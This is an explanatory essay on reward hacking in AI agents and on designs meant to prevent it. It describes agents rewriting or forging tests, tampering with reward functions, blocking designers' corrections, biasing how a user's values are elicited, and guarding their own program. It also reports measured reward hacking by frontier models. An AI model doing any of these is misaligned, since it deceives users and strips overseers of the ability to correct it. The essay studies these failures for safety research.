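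Another remedy is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a divergence penalty had much the same effect as stopping PPO sooner, and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. But a strong penalty can, in effect, stop training too soon. In another of their experiments, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Developers without a gold model have to find the peak by asking people to judge the policy's responses during training.

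Those judgements can also be used to refit the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues predict that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add

β · *d* · log *k*

to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

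The new comparisons need new judgements as well as new responses. Raychev and colleagues' policies generated new pairs of responses throughout training, but the judges stayed fixed, and some policies still got worse. New human judgements can correct a reward model that mispredicts people's choices, but they can't correct faults in those choices. In the GPT-4o case, collecting more thumbs-up data might have strengthened the preference for agreeable answers.

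## Agents that pursue a utility over modelled worlds

A policy trained on a reward model pursues a score that depends on text, video or other observations. A designer can instead give an agent a utility function over worlds and a way to predict which world each plan would produce. The agent then treats its observations as evidence about the world. Designing an agent this way is routine in chess, where programmers know the rules and can define a win. It is harder when the agent must first learn what its world contains.

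### Scoring predicted worlds

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes a design for an agent that starts without a model of its environment. It works as follows:

1. During a training period, the agent acts in order to learn. It looks for the model *q* that best explains its history of actions and observations, and gives shorter models a higher prior probability.
2. The agent matches the designer's description of what matters to something in the model.
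3. For each plan, it uses the model to predict possible histories *h* and the hidden states *z* that might lie behind them.
4. It scores each history by averaging the designer's utility *u* over the hidden states:

   U(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*(*h*, *z*), summed over all *z*.

5. It takes the action with the highest expected total, counting later utilities at a discount.

The second step is necessary because the designer writes the utility function before the model exists. In one of Hibbard's examples, the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designer could describe Smith by his name, address and photographs, and the agent would have to find the part of its model that fits that description. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps looking.

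Suppose the assistant in the repair example can tamper with its tests. As before, a repair works 60% of the time, real tests pass half the time, and the program works in 90% of cases after a pass and 30% after a failure.

| Plan | Chance that the tests pass | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Repair, run the tests, report the result** | 50% | 0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 2.0 |
| **Repair, rewrite the tests so that they always pass, report "working"** | 100% | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |

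An agent rewarded for passing tests has an incentive to rewrite the tests so that they pass. If it instead scores the worlds it predicts its actions would lead to, it has a reason to run the real tests, because the results help it choose a true report.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this kind of tampering in its most general form. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs. The agent writes a small program, and every observation passes through that program before reaching the agent.

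A reward maximiser can program the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Let P be its probability that such a box exists, and *r̄* its average reward if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P · *r̄* + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once

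P > 1 / (2 − *r̄*).

An agent that honestly earns 0.5 per step needs to be 67% sure the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 needs to be 91% sure. Exploring can make either agent sure enough. Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would use the box too, one whose goal is to see certain observations and one that tries to predict its observations correctly. An agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it has written itself.

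Hibbard gives an example in which a utility over the modelled world changes what the agent chooses. In simplified form, a switch keeps its position for four steps and is then reset at random. At each step the agent guesses the next position. If it watches the switch, it can be certain of three guesses in every four and has a 50% chance of getting the other right, so it is right 87.5% of the time. The agent can also give itself any observation it chooses.

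| What earns 1 point | Watching the switch | Using the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The guess matches the observation** | 0.875 | 1 |
| **The guess matches the switch** | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Even when both agents know exactly what the box does, the agent that tries to match the observation uses it, while the agent that tries to match the switch avoids it because it would have to guess without real observations.

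This protection depends on the agent needing information. Hibbard notes that an agent that has accurately modelled a completely predictable environment no longer needs to observe it, and so has no reason to avoid the box. He shows that two example agents refuse the box, but doesn't prove that every agent with a model-based utility would.

The outside world may still matter to a reward maximiser with a delusion box. Ring and Orseau consider a version in which the environment can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the best reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact, since it can give itself the full reward for as long as the program survives. It fakes the reward but leaves its other observations unaltered so that it can watch for threats.

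### Tampering with the reward function

An agent can also change the function that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward function tampering and distinguishes it from tampering with the function's inputs, which is what the delusion box does. For example, a system that receives updates from its manufacturer might write its own update and install a reward function that always returns the maximum.

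The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Suppose the grid has three rocks and one diamond, and the agent can push all of them and can also reverse the sign of the reward function.

| Plan | Reward that the agent will receive | Score under the present function |
| --- | --- | --- |
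| **Bring the diamond** | 1 | 1 |
| **Reverse the function, then bring the rocks** | 3 | −3 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will receive, so it reverses the reward function if it can. An agent that scores future states with its present reward function brings the diamond instead. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation and credit earlier researchers with the idea.

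Causal diagrams can show when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward function. An agent can benefit from influencing something only if a causal chain runs from its decisions, through that thing, to the reward it is maximising. If a design leaves no such chain through the reward function, tampering with that function won't help even a far more capable agent. If there is a chain, the agent might benefit from tampering, but the chain alone doesn't establish that it would.

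Hibbard proves a related result about agents that can rewrite themselves. No rewritten version can do strictly better than the original, judged by the original's present utility function. To do better, it would have to make a better choice at some later point, but the original already makes the best available choice at every point by that function.

The proof has three conditions:

- The agent discounts the future by the same factor at every step. Otherwise it may disagree with the choices its later self would make and want to change them in advance.
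- The environment can't read or change the agent's program. Otherwise someone could offer the agent a large benefit, by its present standards, for adopting a different utility function.
- The agent rewrites itself only for a strict improvement, so it doesn't change its utility function when it is indifferent.

The agent can still improve its model of the world, since it learns the model from past observations.

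The same reasoning applies when the utility function is mistaken. Suppose the designers of the rock-pushing agent reversed the signs by mistake and now want to correct them. The current function would give the corrected agent −1 for bringing a diamond and the uncorrected agent 3 for bringing three rocks, so the agent has a reason to block the correction. Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates to the reward function as a form of tampering.

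### A general theory of utility over histories

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and maximises expected reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the reward with a more general utility function, which scores the history of the agent's actions and observations instead of hidden states. This function can include Hibbard's averages over hidden states, but it can also score a signal in the observations, so the general theory doesn't by itself prevent an agent from using a delusion box.

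Wyeth and Hutter require utility to be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, an agent that can claim a prize of 1 − 1/*t* once, at any step *t*, always does better by waiting another step, but gets nothing if it waits forever. Continuity guarantees a best policy, although some discontinuous utilities have one too. For example, a utility of 1 for never filing a false report and 0 otherwise isn't continuous, but the best policy is never to file one.

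Another difficulty is that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, and no algorithm can identify all of these hypotheses in advance. When a hypothesis stops making predictions, the agent can interpret this as a chance that it will die or as complete ignorance about what happens next. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the reward at step *t* counts for 1/2ᵗ. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Always playing safe is worth

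1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

If the end is death, always taking the risk is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

If a cautious agent interprets the end as ignorance, it can assume the worst possible rewards from then on. No reward in this environment is below 1, so taking the risk is worth 4/3 and the agent takes it. Two agents with the same rewards and the same hypotheses can therefore choose differently if they interpret the end differently. Wyeth and Hutter don't know of strong arguments that the probability missing from a hypothesis tends to match a real chance of death, but they say that treating it as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

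### Errors in the utility and the model

Someone still has to specify the utility function. If the assistant's designer forgets to mention the user's files, a plan that deletes them to make the program run has the same utility as one that leaves them alone. The designer's description may also match the wrong part of the model. During training, "the program works" and "the tests pass" may almost always be true together. An assistant that matches the description to the test results is again pursuing a signal, even though its utility function takes a modelled world as input. The description can also lose its meaning when the agent revises its ontology. De Blanc's translation method and Wentworth's pointers problem concern how to match the description to the right part of the model.

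The model can also be wrong. Suppose the assistant doesn't understand that rewriting the tests makes them uninformative, and expects a program that passes the rewritten tests to work 90% of the time. It then values rewriting the tests at 2.7 instead of 1.8, and prefers it to honest testing, which is worth 2.0. An agent that searches many plans tends to find those its model overrates, just as a policy finds the responses that a reward model overrates.

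In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard replies that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler problems. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair. Accidents like this give an agent and its designers a chance to notice the mistake. A model that wrongly represents rewritten tests as reliable is harder to correct, because the test results seem to confirm it.

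### Treating the utility function as unknown

An agent that is certain of its utility function has no reason to ask what people want. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead. As *value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent has rules for updating its probabilities for these functions as it acts and observes. It scores a future history by

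Σ P(U | *h*) · U(*h*), summed over all U in the pool.

Suppose the assistant can fix a program with a quick patch or a full rewrite, and doesn't know whether the user cares more about speed or reliability.

| What the user values | Probability | Patch | Rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Speed** | 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| **Reliability** | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Average** | | 1.8 | 1.4 |

If the assistant has to choose now, it should write the patch. If it can ask first and the user answers truthfully, its expected utility is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so it should ask unless asking reduces utility by more than 0.8.

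A badly chosen updating rule can give the agent a reason to interfere with what it learns. Suppose the rule is that the user values whatever she ticks on a form, and the assistant can word the form so that she is certain to tick "speed". The assistant then gets a utility of 3 from a biased form but only 2.6 from a neutral one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies agents whose present values lead them to manipulate how they acquire new ones. He says the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but that general agents with the required features were not yet known.

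In this example, the assistant can solve the problem by treating the tick as evidence about something that was already true before she saw the form. If the wording would have made her tick "speed" either way, the tick is not evidence. The probabilities then stay at 0.6 and 0.4, the patch is still worth 1.8, and the neutral form is the better choice.

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises the more basic difficulty that a system seems to need some further standard to judge one supposedly final value against another. In Dewey's design, that standard is the pool of utility functions and the updating rule, which the designers have to choose before the agent learns anything.

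### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, include the person in the problem as a second player. In their game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game:

- A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(*s*, *a*, *b*; θ). Here *s* is the state, *a* and *b* are their two actions, and θ describes what the person wants.
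- The person knows θ. The assistant starts with only a prior probability P(θ) for each possibility.
- The assistant sees what the person does and updates its probabilities.
- Both choose policies that maximise the same expected return.

The assistant never receives θ or the reward as a signal that it could fake. It has to infer the reward from what the person does, using Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) · P(θ) / P(action).

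Suppose the assistant sees the user choose a rewrite over a patch for a similar program, and assumes that she follows the Bradley–Terry model. If she values speed, the chance of this choice is σ(1 − 3) = 0.12. If she values reliability, it is σ(2 − 0) = 0.88. The probability that she values reliability rises from 0.4 to

0.4 × 0.88 / (0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12) = 0.83.

The patch is now worth 0.17 × 3 = 0.5 and the rewrite 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 2 = 1.8, so the assistant switches to the rewrite. The most utility it should give up for a truthful answer falls from 0.8 to 0.34. A reward model fitted in the usual way would score rewrites higher but wouldn't show whether asking again is worthwhile.

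In an assistance game, the person also has a reason to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where only the person knows θ, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But if the person makes two staples, the robot infers that she prefers them and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51. The best demonstration is therefore one of each, even though she would make two staples if she ignored the robot.

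Solving such games exactly becomes impractical when there are many possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) built a much larger assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. An assistant helps a person construct a building without being told what it should look like, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Their method trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, then uses these predictions to search for good plans, as the program AlphaZero does in chess. It outperformed standard reinforcement learning and imitation learning in this game. In a study with people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed to finish their buildings.

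This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems. But the researchers knew in advance that every goal was a building, and nobody has a comparable list of everything a person might value.

### When the prior or the choice model is wrong

The benefits of an assistance game depend on the assistant's assumptions. Suppose the user chose the rewrite only because her employer requires one for that program. Her choice is then not evidence of whether she values speed or reliability, so the probabilities should have stayed at 0.6 and 0.4. At those probabilities, the patch is worth 1.8 and the rewrite 1.4, but the assistant does the rewrite.

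More observations make this worse. After five compulsory rewrites, the assistant is more than 99.99% sure that she values reliability, so it sees almost no value in asking her. Its uncertainty gave it a reason to ask, and the wrong choice model has removed that uncertainty without giving it the right answer. The assistant also can't learn the correct choice model from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows.

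A wrong prior causes similar trouble. Suppose the user wants nobody to change the program until an audit is finished, but the assistant considers only the possibilities that she wants speed or reliability. Its prior probability for the true explanation is 0, and Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 by the strength of the evidence, so nothing the user does can raise it. If she tries to stop the repair, the assistant has to interpret this as a sign that she wants a faster fix or a more reliable one.

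A broader prior helps, but a designer still has to decide what it contains. Researchers who study how people infer one another's motives face the same decision. The model in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) infers a person's values by inverting an assumed link between utilities and choices, and researchers can replace its utility function without changing how it updates. The paper compares 526 utility functions, generated by switching 17 settings on or off, such as whether gains and losses have separate parameters. Even these cover only preferences about how payoffs are shared between people.

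An assistant that gives some probability to "none of the above" would have more reason to keep asking. But to act on that possibility, it also needs to estimate how bad each plan would be if its other hypotheses were all wrong.

### Rewards from checked outcomes

Developers can also check the outcome directly instead of relying on an evaluator's opinion. A program might get a reward of 1 if it passes a set of tests, and a mathematics answer might get 1 if it matches the known solution. This removes the problem of the evaluator who trusts 90% of the assistant's reports, because a persuasive report doesn't help a program pass its tests.

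The reward is still a signal, so it can't reflect a fault that the tests miss. An agent can also raise it without doing the task. Everitt and colleagues classify rewriting the tests as reward function tampering and forging the test results as input tampering. They use a separate category, gaming, for exploiting the reward without tampering with it, as when a program recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

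Such exploits matter most on difficult tasks. Suppose an assistant tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts and that the exploit always works. On an easy task, it finds a real solution in 50% of attempts, so only about 2% of rewarded attempts are exploits. On a hard task, it finds a real solution in 0.1% of attempts, so about 91% of rewarded attempts are exploits, and training mostly teaches the exploit.

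Measured rates of reward hacking vary widely between tasks. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring in fewer than one in a hundred attempts at one large set of tasks, but in almost a third of attempts at a smaller set where models could see how the scoring worked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by violating the instructions. On one version, a leading model of the time passed in most of its attempts. That rate doesn't show how often the model would cheat on ordinary work, where it can usually succeed without cheating.

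Developers can lock the test files and keep some tests secret, which makes it harder for an agent to tamper with the tests or store the answers. But even secret tests check only the behaviour they cover.
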